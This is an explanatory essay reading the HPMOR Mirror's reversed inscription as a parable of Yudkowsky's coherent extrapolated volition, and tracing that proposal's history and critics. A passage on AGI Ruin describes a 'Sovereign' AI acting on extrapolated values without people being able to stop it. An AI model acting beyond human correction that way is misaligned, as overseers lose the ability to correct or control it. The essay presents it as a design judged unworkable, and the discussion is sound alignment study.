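# The Mirror in Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality as a parable of coherent extrapolated volition

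## What does the Mirror's inscription say, and what is coherent extrapolated volition?

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a novel-length fan fiction that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online, chapter by chapter, between 2010 and 2015. It retells Harry's first year at wizarding school in a changed version of J. K. Rowling's world, where he knows a good deal of science and tries to understand magic by experiment. Yudkowsky is better known for work on artificial intelligence. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how people might build AI far more capable than themselves without a catastrophe. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him why he writes fiction, and he answered that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience".

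Near the end of HPMOR, the characters reach an ancient mirror in a golden frame, with a line of writing on its back. The Mirror reworks Rowling's Mirror of Erised, which shows viewers their heart's desire. Read backwards, the writing includes the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), the name of a proposal Yudkowsky published in 2004 about the goal people should give to a very powerful AI. In brief, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that they would want the same things.

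### From "Erised" to "noitilov"

In *Chapter 109* of HPMOR, Harry stands in front of the Mirror with Professor Quirrell, the school's Defense teacher, who is really the dark wizard Lord Voldemort. Quirrell wants the Philosopher's Stone, which the Mirror guards, and holds hostages to make Harry help. To show that force is useless, he sends a magical fire against the Mirror's golden back. The fire vanishes, and a row of runes in no known alphabet appears. Harry guesses that the fire burned off a minor concealing spell. When he asks what the Mirror does, Quirrell tells him to read the answer in the runes, and Harry finds that he can.

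He says "noitilov detalo partxe tnere hoc ruoy tu becafruoy ton wo hsi", which echoes the writing on the Mirror of Erised in Rowling's book. Reversing the letters of either line and then moving the spaces turns it into English.

| Step | Rowling | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Erised stra ehru oyt ube cafru oyt on wohsi | noitilov detalo partxe tnere hoc ruoy tu becafruoy ton wo hsi |
| Letters reversed | ishow no tyo urfac ebu tyo urhe arts desire | ish ow not yourfaceb ut your coh erent extrap olated volition |
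| Gaps moved | I show not your face but your heart's desire | I show not your face but your coherent extrapolated volition |

The two sentences are the same up to the second "your". Yudkowsky has replaced "heart's desire" and nothing else.

Readers decoded the inscription on the first day in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015* (Gondolinian, 2015), on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. When one of them asked why the spacing was so strange, Vaniver quoted Rowling's line, which has equally arbitrary breaks. Another commenter, lerjj, read the decoded words as ordinary English and could not see what they added to Rowling's version. Jost replied that they were probably a technical term with capital letters. The commenter linkhyrule5 showed why the difference matters with the example of Harry's friend Ron, who in Rowling's book sees himself in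 the mirror as Head Boy. A mirror of extrapolated volition should not show Ron that, because within ten years he will have outgrown the ambition.

### The Words of False Comprehension

Harry gets no such help. Quirrell calls the runes the Words of False Comprehension. Harry feels he knows what the rune for "noitilov" means, but he can only say that it means noitilov. If somebody asked him whether the ton wo was ruoy or becafruoy, he could say "Yes" with full confidence, though that doesn't answer an either/or question. When he tries to connect any of these ideas to any other idea, he can't. He has the sensation of understanding, but can't draw any consequences from it or use it to make a testable prediction.

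Quirrell had hoped that the words "might be understandable to a student of Muggle science" (Muggles are people without magic), but they are not, and no character in the chapter reverses the letters. The decoded sentence is a message to the reader. Reversing the letters would not have helped the characters much, since the story takes place in 1992, twelve years before Yudkowsky published the term "coherent extrapolated volition".

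Harry's gloss on the runes is less random than it looks. He believes that they tell him to detalo the noitilov until it reaches partxe, and then to keep the part that is both tnere and hoc. With each nonsense word reversed, the instruction is to "olated" the volition until it reaches "extrap", then keep the part that is both "erent" and "coh". The arbitrary spacing has split the words "extrapolated" and "coherent" in two. Harry has taken one half of "extrapolated" for a verb and the other for a stopping point, and the halves of "coherent" for two separate properties. Once the halves are rejoined, his gloss gives a correct two-step procedure, which is to extrapolate the volition and then keep the part that is coherent.

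The inscription's backwards order makes the phrase easier to understand. In English, the adjective for the last operation comes first, as in "coherent extrapolated volition". Harry reads "volition" first, then "extrapolated", then "coherent", which matches the order in which somebody would have to extrapolate the volition and test it for coherence.

### Two boxes and a diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explains "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in only one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred decides on box A, there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition.

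A helper who knows where the diamond is and still hands over box A has followed Fred's instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what went wrong. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will predictably wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and "box A" was only his guess at how to get it. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B. The rest of the proposal builds on this last account. The helper holds Fred's desire fixed, corrects a single belief, and works out what he would then choose. This is an extrapolation, but such a small one that people ordinarily just say Fred wants box B.

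Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to act on it. The helper could take it into account and still treat Fred in very different ways, such as advising him, opening both boxes, handing him B, burning A with a flamethrower, secretly moving the diamond into A, or letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

In a harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question for his volition is what the code of a Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's name for a safe and beneficial one) should look like. Learning one fact would no longer be enough for Fred to answer. He would need years of education and would have to face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different possible Freds would end up with different code. Today's Fred might not recognise any of these later Freds. Still, some of his present wishes apply.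 He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips.

### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky's one-sentence definition of CEV, given "in poetic terms", describes "our wish" under a series of conditions. The first four conditions change the people doing the wishing.

The diamond case illustrates "if we knew more." The phrase "thought faster" covers thinking better as well as quicker. For example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would find and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

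"Were more the people we wished we were" is the most morally important phrase in the definition. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts other people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, judging it by Fred's own standard rather than the programmer's. The method depends on using people's own standards, but this is also a risk, because a person whose deepest wish was to become more ruthless would extrapolate in that direction.

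"Had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation should model people developing with one another rather than in isolation. People change their minds by living and arguing with others, and Yudkowsky wants to include the social forces that make people kinder.

Under two further clauses, the AI should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". If humanity's future depends on choices it has not made yet, the extrapolation diverges, and the AI should leave the options open and wait. Yudkowsky says coherence is not a simple majority vote, because the strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

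The sentence ends with "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which gives the people being modelled control over the method. Before the process determines what Fred wants, it has to determine which of his desires he would want it to consider. The process must also be able to rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated wishes favour that.

### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

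An AI following this definition would need to estimate how far its results can be trusted. Yudkowsky offers three measures for this, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

*Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best possible forecast is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain indignantly if you did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. Your actual decision is at zero distance. At short distance, you would agree as soon as somebody explained the wish. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, your present self would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible".

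Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions have little spread or muddle on the point and face no strong disagreement. It rises as more people agree and as they care more. Yudkowsky requires much less coherence to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

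The obvious objection is that people want incompatible things and will go on wanting them. Yudkowsky argues that they disagree less than they appear to. Some quarrels rest on factual mistakes and would dissolve with more knowledge. Others come from impulses that people would give less room if they were the people they wished they were. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the wishes of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King, who love everyone, add up. This argument is only suggestive, and the proposal does not rest on it. Yudkowsky forbids the process to manufacture agreement, and "humanity does not want anything coherent" has to remain a possible result. In that case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. A young AI should never guess when spread and muddle grow too large, but should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

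Yudkowsky also warns people against trying this on each other, because humans extrapolate badly and are strongly inclined to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept his decision.

### Whose volition

In the 2004 document, the volition belongs to humankind. The programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who happen to hold the job, so they get no larger vote than anyone else. To support this, Yudkowsky asks what advice you would give al-Qaeda terrorists who are writing a superintelligence and fear getting it wrong. You couldn't usefully tell them to install your values, nor could they usefully tell you to install theirs, but each side could advise the other to distrust its present self, extrapolate, and include the whole world. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give them.

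Yudkowsky prefers a collective process to giving each person an AI that serves that person's own volition. A collective process could decide to switch to an individual one, but an individual one could never redesign the rules by which the separate volitions interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He admits that the collective process could go badly. If only 20% of people turned out to care about fairness, the rest might vote for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility" but declines to rule it out with a bill of rights, because he thinks programmers who fix the result in advance have taken over the world. He would allow only a Last Judge, one person who looks at the predicted outcome and can approve or reject it but not change it.

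*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky wrote around 2016 for the online encyclopedia Arbital, narrows "humankind" to the people alive when the AI runs. Animals and the dead do not get votes of their own. He argues that if we ought to care about them, our own extrapolated volitions will reflect that, and that including only the living is a simple rule everybody in the present political process can accept. A commenter on the page saw no reason why equal votes for the living would be the obvious point of agreement, since rich people might propose weighting votes by current influence and parents might want votes for future generations. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs, which is a serious problem for a proposal meant partly to give people nothing to fight over.

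The inscription has "your" where the 2004 definition has "our". "Your" can be singular or plural, so we can't tell from the wording alone whether the Mirror is supposed to extrapolate the volition of one viewer or of a group.

### What became of the proposal

The exclamation "This essay is already obsolete!" in the 2004 document refers to a narrow correction, though some readers have taken it for a retraction. Two days after the first draft, Yudkowsky noticed that he had confused CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first process that determines what people want to run next, with CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement. The rules about how much agreement an action needs, including the one about cheesecake, mostly belong to the Nice Place to Live. Building them into the initial dynamic might make it too hard for humanity ever to vote to remove them. Yudkowsky left the definition of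 CEV unchanged, but added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

He did not. In 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still referred readers to the CEV document for the point that programmers must not build an AI around values they happen to like. He called that point "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he had to say about Friendly AI.

By the time of the Arbital page, a year or so after HPMOR ended, CEV had become an ideal to pursue later. It was what you should do with a superintelligence if you could reliably give it any goal, however complicated. Nobody should try it on the first AI, which should have a limited task that would get humanity out of immediate danger. CEV might then be a goal that everyone could accept for the second AI.

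Yudkowsky's tone was much darker in *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He considered building a "CEV-style Sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so that people could safely let it act without being able to stop it. He judged this "unworkable" on a first try because what the AI would have to be taught is too strange and complicated. The alternative, an AI that accepts correction even though its goals differ from ours, also seemed unworkable to him, though less so.

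In a signed 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky went further, writing that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even with a long time to think. Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in one method of combining volitions, a negotiation in which a random person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, the random dictator is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such problems, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

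The aim behind the proposal has lasted better than the plan. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book urging the world to stop building superintelligence for now. In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?", part of the book's online supplement, they write that humanity should build one "someday", after learning far more, and that a civilisation locked forever into twenty-first-century values "sounds outright dystopian". They do not mention CEV there, but in 2004 Yudkowsky was already worried that people a few years on might see us as barbarians.

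## Which of the Mirror's powers match the proposal, and which do not?

Apart from the inscription, almost everything we learn in Chapter 109 about the Mirror's powers comes from Quirrell, who is repeating what he has read or heard. He warns Harry that scholars have written so many lies about ancient things that "it is hard to be sure of anything by now". He also speaks in English rather than Parseltongue, the snake language he and Harry use to question each other when they need the truth. But he wants Harry's help in getting the Stone, so he has a reason to be accurate. He reports five powers and is careful about how good the evidence is for each.

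| Reported power | Quirrell's evidence | Nearest feature of CEV |
|---|---|---|
| It creates small alternate realms, which can store people and objects | Sceptical, famous wizards whose word has otherwise proved reliable | The models an AI would use to work out what people would want |
| It has a "true moral orientation" | "Several authorities" claim it, but he is unsure what it means | Values drawn from people's wishes, including the wish to be better |
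| It treats everyone by the same rule | "Most tales agree" | An equal vote for each person |
| It responds only to states of mind that people reach through their own choices | "So it is said in several places" | Correcting false beliefs and leaving out desires a person would disown |
| It shows viewers a world in which one of their desires has come true | Dumbledore or Perenelle "seems to have evoked" this previously unknown ability | The extrapolated wish itself |

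### A moral orientation

Quirrell supposes that moralists would call the torturing Cruciatus Curse evil and the protective Patronus Charm good. He can't guess what they would consider more moral than that. His one example is a claim that phoenixes came into our world from a realm inside the Mirror.

On the plainest reading, somebody built a standard of goodness into the Mirror, and it applies whatever the viewer wants. Yudkowsky designed CEV to avoid building in such a standard. In the 2004 document, he criticises people who would give an AI "Four Great Moral Principles" or ten commandments. Suppose that what humans value is a sum of many components, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅. A programmer who tries to copy the first ten will get only rough versions, V₁ to V₁₀, and will lose U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ completely. The resulting AI might protect everyone from harm but take away their liberty, because liberty was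 not on the list. A longer list would not solve the problem. Arbital mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of dozens of things worth having for their own sake, including life, consciousness, health and pleasure, and Yudkowsky says it is still incomplete.

Yudkowsky has a theory that when I ask what is right, I am asking what I would want if I knew the facts, had considered the arguments and understood myself. If he is correct, a device that followed extrapolated volition would be aimed at what is right without containing a list of goods, and a wizard might reasonably call that a moral orientation. But Yudkowsky was less confident of CEV's goodness than Quirrell's authorities are of the Mirror's. He wrote in 2004 that CEV would have "no moral authority" and that he would not have to change his opinions to agree with it. He thought that extrapolation would bring out the light in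 human nature, but added, "I'm not sure about this part."

### One rule for everyone

According to Quirrell, nobody can give the Mirror a rule about a particular person. Perenelle, who has long owned the Stone, cannot tell the Mirror to give it only to her, and Dumbledore cannot reserve the Stone for someone who wishes to return it to Nicholas Flamel. Quirrell compares this to the blindness that philosophers attribute to ideal justice.

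This is the closest match of the five. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it's only fair that he own the world. To decide whether to listen to Dennis, Yudkowsky asks other people what general policy he should follow, and warns them, "I'll delete your name from any advice you give me." People who can't put their own names in place of Dennis's have little reason to recommend that anyone own the world.

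Removing the names does not ensure equal treatment, however. Harry works out that Dumbledore could still trap Voldemort with a general rule about some quality of Voldemort's. A rule that returned the Stone only to whoever remembered placing it there could also single out one person without naming anybody. Quirrell says the Mirror treats everyone alike "whatever rule may be in force", and that would include a bad rule. CEV counts everybody's extrapolated wishes in choosing the rules, while people who stand before the Mirror have no say in them. Even CEV guarantees equality only at the start, since a majority might vote to exclude everyone else from the next version of the process.

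### Honest minds and small worlds

The Mirror supposedly disregards False Memories and the Confundus Charm, a spell that makes its target believe something false. CEV doesn't rely on people's current beliefs either, but the likeness is weak, because CEV corrects for what people don't know rather than for magical tampering. Quirrell had prepared two students, Nott and Greengrass, by telling them different stories about why somebody had to remove the Stone. He evidently expected the Mirror to accept a belief based on a lie, as long as no spell had put it there. CEV would not accept it, because the students would drop the belief if they knew more. Fred, too, chooses the box without the diamond entirely by himself, and an extrapolation corrects him using knowledge from outside his mind.

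The realms match even less well. An AI extrapolating people's wishes would need some internal model of those people, but Yudkowsky does not want anyone living in it. He worried that a very detailed simulation of a person might become a person, and he accepted that banning such simulations could make the predictions less accurate. The Mirror's realms are supposed to hold real people, and perhaps once held phoenixes. In the thread Gondolinian started, SilentCal could see why the Mirror's makers might want a device for viewing volitions, but not why people could put things in and take them out. Perhaps visitors were meant to live in the room of their heart's desire, but SilentCal found this unsatisfactory because somebody might want more than one room.

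### Your volition or ours

In Quirrell's description, each of the Mirror's viewers sees a world in which one of their own desires has come true, and nobody else's wishes seem to matter. CEV concerns the wishes of humankind, and Yudkowsky argued against starting from separate individuals. One of his arguments is that parents expect a baby to grow into an ordinary adult, but a six-month-old's mind doesn't contain that plan. If an AI extrapolated only the baby's wishes, it might produce a kind of super-infant instead. A collective volition can take account of what other people want for the child.

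The best reply is that "coherent" can apply to one person. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits all three preferences. A helper could still ask what this person would choose if offered all three toppings, or what they would want after someone explained the inconsistency.

People can also disagree with their past and future selves. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article, discusses simulating several versions of one person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a parliament. A commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky likes this idea because it could combine several possible volitions "even within a single person". The article also suggests that humanity's CEV might depend on working out individual CEVs first,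 so the Mirror could be showing an earlier stage of the same process.

The individual reading makes "your coherent extrapolated volition" a sensible phrase for a single viewer. But a parliament of my possible selves includes none of the people I might hurt, whose strong objections would count against my plans in a collective process. The individual reading therefore loses much of what made the proposal fair.

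### A desire or a volition

According to its inscription, the Mirror shows an extrapolated volition, but the illusion shows a desire, much as the Mirror of Erised does. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) has an example of how different the two can be, in which a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. A mirror of desire could show her the wedding, but a mirror of extrapolated volition should not, since she would stop wanting the marriage if she knew how it would turn out.

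Quirrell refers to "this setting of the Mirror" and thinks that Dumbledore or Perenelle brought out an ability nobody knew about. The inscription could therefore describe what the Mirror was built to do, while the illusion is something a later owner got it to do. This is the best explanation for the mismatch, although the inscription reads "I show" and mentions no other settings.

SilentCal suggested instead that the Mirror may extrapolate only a little. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this. He expected the gap between people's decisions and their volitions to shrink as they became wiser, until they could vote directly. A sufficiently wise viewer would therefore see much the same thing whether the Mirror extrapolated a little or a lot. Most viewers are not that wise, so the amount of extrapolation would greatly affect what they see.

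### Ron, Dumbledore and Voldemort

Ron would probably outgrow his vision of himself as Head Boy, but it is harder to say what a mirror of extrapolated volition would show him instead. He is eleven, and his possible adult selves may want quite different things, which Yudkowsky calls spread. In Rowling's book, Dumbledore says Ron sees this vision because his brothers have always overshadowed him. In most of his futures, Ron might still wish to be valued for himself.

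Rowling's Dumbledore tells Harry that he sees himself holding thick woollen socks. Pottermore's *What we learned about Professor Dumbledore from the Mirror of Erised* calls this answer evasive, and the true one, revealed much later, concerns his family. In HPMOR, Quirrell guesses that Dumbledore would see himself reunited with his parents, brother and sister in death, and would want to die rather than have them return to life. The commenter Ben Pace thought this was like Ron seeing what he currently wants. Nornagest replied that Dumbledore is very old and famously wise, so he has little maturing left to do.

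But an extrapolation would also correct Dumbledore's factual beliefs, and he could be wise and still mistaken about an afterlife. His desire and his extrapolated volition may well agree if there is one. Otherwise, he is like Fred, who asks for the wrong box. If Dumbledore knew there was no afterlife, he might want his family alive again, and a mirror of extrapolated volition would show him that instead.

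A mirror of desire would presumably show Voldemort living forever with nobody able to oppose him, while a mirror of extrapolated volition might show a kinder future, or only a better-planned version of the same one.

### Does extrapolation make a cruel person good?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think that cruelty often would not survive extrapolation. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Fred would give up his plan to kill Steve if he hated Steve less, and a campaigner against green shoes might relent on seeing how much bitterness lay behind the campaign. People who complain that everyone else is a "rotten bastard", Yudkowsky argues, must be comparing humanity with something nicer that a human mind imagined. Extrapolation is his attempt to draw on that ability to imagine something nicer.

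In each of these examples, however, the person already has something in them that objects to the cruelty once they understand it, and Voldemort may not. Yudkowsky says that the extrapolation has to "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self", so it can't give Voldemort a kindness that nothing in him would lead to. On Arbital, Yudkowsky returns to his old worry about an uncaring majority and considers the possibility that 90% of people are "selfish bastards at the core" and would stay that way under any reasonable extrapolation.

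Yudkowsky's remedy is to let the extrapolated volition of the AI project's contributors accept or reject the result for all of humanity. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power. Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in this, because people who approve of acting unilaterally can hardly complain when others unilaterally exclude them. A collective process could deal with Voldemort this way, but a mirror whose result is based only on his volition could not.

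Philosophers have faced a similar question in ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for you is what a better-informed version of you would advise you to pursue. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton starts with a person A and imagines A+, who has complete knowledge of A's nature and circumstances and reasons flawlessly about how to achieve goals. A+ then considers what he would want to want if he were in A's place. For example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what A+ wants for A, rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. For instance, A might badly need information that A+ already has.

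Railton does not expect A+ to be kind. He writes that some people might be made so that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing, and that denying this would be wishful thinking. He therefore separates what is good for a person from what is morally good, so we can condemn cruelty even if it sometimes benefits people. On this view, Voldemort-Plus might advise Voldemort to be cruel more efficiently. CEV could do more to improve him, because it also considers any wish he has to be a better person and how he would develop among other people. But he may have no such wish, and the company of others may not change him.

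Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. According to the LessWrong article, he claims that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can prevent us from judging another fairly. Voldemort, for example, might have to live a life with friends before he could know its value. The Dark Lord and the version of him who had lived that life might then be too repelled by each other to judge each other's lives fairly.

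Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process could drive the adviser insane. A parliament of selves avoids the amnesia, but someone has to decide which selves to include. According to the article, a random choice could produce "a vote by the mad". In Voldemort's case, the selection could determine whether the result was kind or cruel.

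In the comments on the article, Yudkowsky argues against giving full weight to what every possible self wants, using the example of a future in which he is a heroin addict. The addict would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but Yudkowsky does not want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge the possible lives by his current values. This seems sensible for heroin, but it also makes Voldemort harder to reform. If the addict's love of heroin does not count in its own right, then neither does a reformed Voldemort's love of kindness, unless something in the present Voldemort already favours it. Extrapolation can probably improve people who, like Fred, would rather not hate anyone, but for people without that wish, Railton's warning is more convincing than Yudkowsky's hope.

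### Could the Mirror work it out?

One reader on LessWrong doubted that the Mirror could compute a volition. The reader argued that, until the Mirror appeared, a computer could have simulated the novel's world efficiently. Time travel reaches back only six hours, for example, and Harry fails when he tries to use it to solve a hard computational problem. But the reader guessed that there was no efficient way to calculate what somebody would want after a great deal of learning and reflection.

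Yudkowsky proposes that an AI approximate CEV. In his comments on the LessWrong article, he compares the problem to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could search every line of play and never make a mistake. Real programs can't, but the exact definition of winning gives them something to approximate. In the 2004 document, he suggests that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some point, and that this might be enough to choose what to run next.

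This answer works better for CEV than for the Mirror. Yudkowsky thought an AI might predict some shared wishes of a population much more reliably than the wishes of one individual, and the Mirror has to predict an individual's. SilentCal suggested that the Mirror might use the viewer's own brainpower. It then could not extrapolate much further than the viewer could, which would help explain why it shows people something so close to what they already want.

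## What does the legend of the Mirror's makers say about building a safe wish-granting device?

Quirrell tells Harry that nobody knows how old the Mirror is, but he has a favourite story about its makers, which he found written on a metal wall in a place nobody had visited for centuries. In the story, some of the people of Atlantis, a lost civilisation of powerful wizards, foresaw the end of their world and set out to build a device that would prevent it.

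The finished device would have been "an absolutely stable existence", able to withstand unlimited magic and use it to grant wishes. The makers also faced what the story calls "the vastly harder task" of preventing the catastrophes that any sane person would expect unlimited wishes to cause.

Atlanteans sometimes praised the building of the Mirror as a noble public endeavour, but on any given day nearly all of them had something more important to do than help. Even the nobles ignored the possibility that somebody else would gain power they could never challenge. The few makers worked in conditions that were "not so much dramatically arduous, as pointlessly annoying", and Atlantis perished with the device "still far from complete".

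As Quirrell retells it, the story doesn't mention a mirror. He connects it to the Mirror because it reminds him of something Merlin wrote, and he admits that he may just prefer this tale to "a hundred other legends". He finds it believable partly because it resembles his own experience in ways that people don't usually invent. But he doesn't address a problem with its origin. According to other legends, only the Mirror survived when every other effect of Atlantis was erased from Time. An Atlantean inscription should have vanished too, so if those legends are right, somebody wrote the story later, and we don't know how they knew it.

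### Merlin's lump of cheese

Quirrell is surer about Merlin, who used the Mirror as a tool and left written instructions saying that it did not need to be sealed away. Merlin explained that the makers had taken great pains to stop the Mirror from destroying the world, and that it would be easier to destroy the world with a lump of cheese, though this does not entirely reassure Harry.

Cheese is harmless because it can't do much, but nobody designed it to resist misuse, so an ingenious wizard could presumably make it part of something terrible. Merlin thought the Mirror was safer than cheese even though it is far more powerful, so its safety must come from its design. That design also has to work no matter who uses the Mirror, since Merlin did not insist on locks or trusted guardians.

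However, Merlin is only comparing ways to destroy the world. A device could pass his test and still ruin somebody's life. It could also pass by refusing every wish, but then it would not have saved Atlantis.

### The mother in the burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why a wish can go wrong even if nothing in the device is malicious. It describes an imaginary gadget called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until the outcome the user specified happens. If the user asks for heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads.

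The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, such as 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The new odds come from multiplying each outcome's ordinary probability by its chance of escaping a reset. That gives 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails, so tails is 99 times as likely as heads. Someone with a machine that produces money could make resets slightly less likely for each extra dollar, and so aim for as much money as possible without knowing the maximum.

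Now your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. The Pump can't process English, so you show it her photograph and make resets less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body far from the centre. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which you press it will almost certainly reset. But the button doesn't save either of you, because a burning beam kills you before you can reach it.

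You could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. A human rescuer would not need either rule, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. Yudkowsky compares this to a mistake by some early biologists, who considered only the solutions they would have used themselves. They expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters tried it, the animals became cannibals that ate young females in particular.

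Adding more rules to a wish-granting device does not help much, because almost anything you care about could turn out to matter. You would probably let the family dog die to save your mother, but you would rather it lived. Your choice might also change if saving her meant trading a convicted murderer's life for hers, if he died trying to rescue her, if every copy of a Bach fugue were lost, or if she had a terminal illness and only eighteen months to live. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks a finite description could cover all the judgments a person would make, but it would be long.

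The only safe genie, then, is one that shares all your standards, and you could ask it to do what you should wish for. Yudkowsky had tried to define something very similar three years earlier with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is a good reason for a wish-granting device to have an inscription about volition.

### What unlimited magic adds

The danger depends on how strongly the Pump favors getting your mother farther away. Suppose a firefighter has a one-in-ten chance of carrying her out, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the gas main will explode and throw her farther. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the extra distance makes it more than 100,000 times as likely as the rescue to avoid a reset. A weak Pump would therefore usually produce the rescue, but a strong one could produce the explosion. Yudkowsky says that a still more powerful genie might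 use a nuclear weapon or fling her out of the Solar System.

The Outcome Pump at least has a crude limit, because its time machine breaks down before it can produce an outcome that is too improbable. The Atlanteans wanted a device that unlimited magic could not break. Making it perfectly stable would have removed this limit and made disasters harder to prevent. Quirrell considers it a sensible precaution to show the user an illusion of the wish come true. This would be better than a Regret Button because the user could refuse the wish before it was granted, but they would still have to notice what was wrong in the illusion.

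In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand human values. He says his point was about how much information it takes to specify those values, and so how complicated a goal we would have to get a machine to pursue. A machine might correctly predict that you would hate the explosion and still cause it. Similarly, the Atlanteans could have built a device that read every wisher's mind correctly without finishing the harder task of making it act on what the wishers valued.

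### An unfinished device that works

If the Mirror is the makers' device, it works surprisingly well for something that was far from complete. In the story on the wall, the device would become absolutely stable only once it was finished. But in other legends the Mirror already has this stability, which is how it outlasted Atlantis. The makers may have got further than the story suggests, or they may have been building something else. Quirrell also warns that the legends about stability may be fabrications.

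Readers in the thread Gondolinian started offered several explanations. DanArmak thought that the Mirror was an unsatisfactory attempt at a Friendly AI, since it could make only one room at a time, not whole universes. SilentCal called the makers "Atlantean-MIRI" and suggested that they built the Mirror to view people's volitions, to guide something much more powerful that they planned to unleash. MathMage gave a 5% chance that the makers had finished the Mirror and that the Atlanteans had moved into it. Another reader, jimrandomh, thought it far more likely that the Mirror had caused the catastrophe, which would make Merlin's confidence in it badly misplaced.

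SilentCal's explanation fits best. The Mirror would then be a working part of an unfinished project, which would explain why it can show people their wishes but apparently can't make them come true in the outside world. This explanation assumes that the story on the wall treats two devices as one. If SilentCal is right, the makers sensibly finished the part that finds out what people want before the part that acts on it.

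### The Singularity Institute

SilentCal's nickname for the makers refers to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, it dates from 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013, partway through HPMOR's publication. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky (April 2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute had become a public charity and could accept tax-deductible donations.

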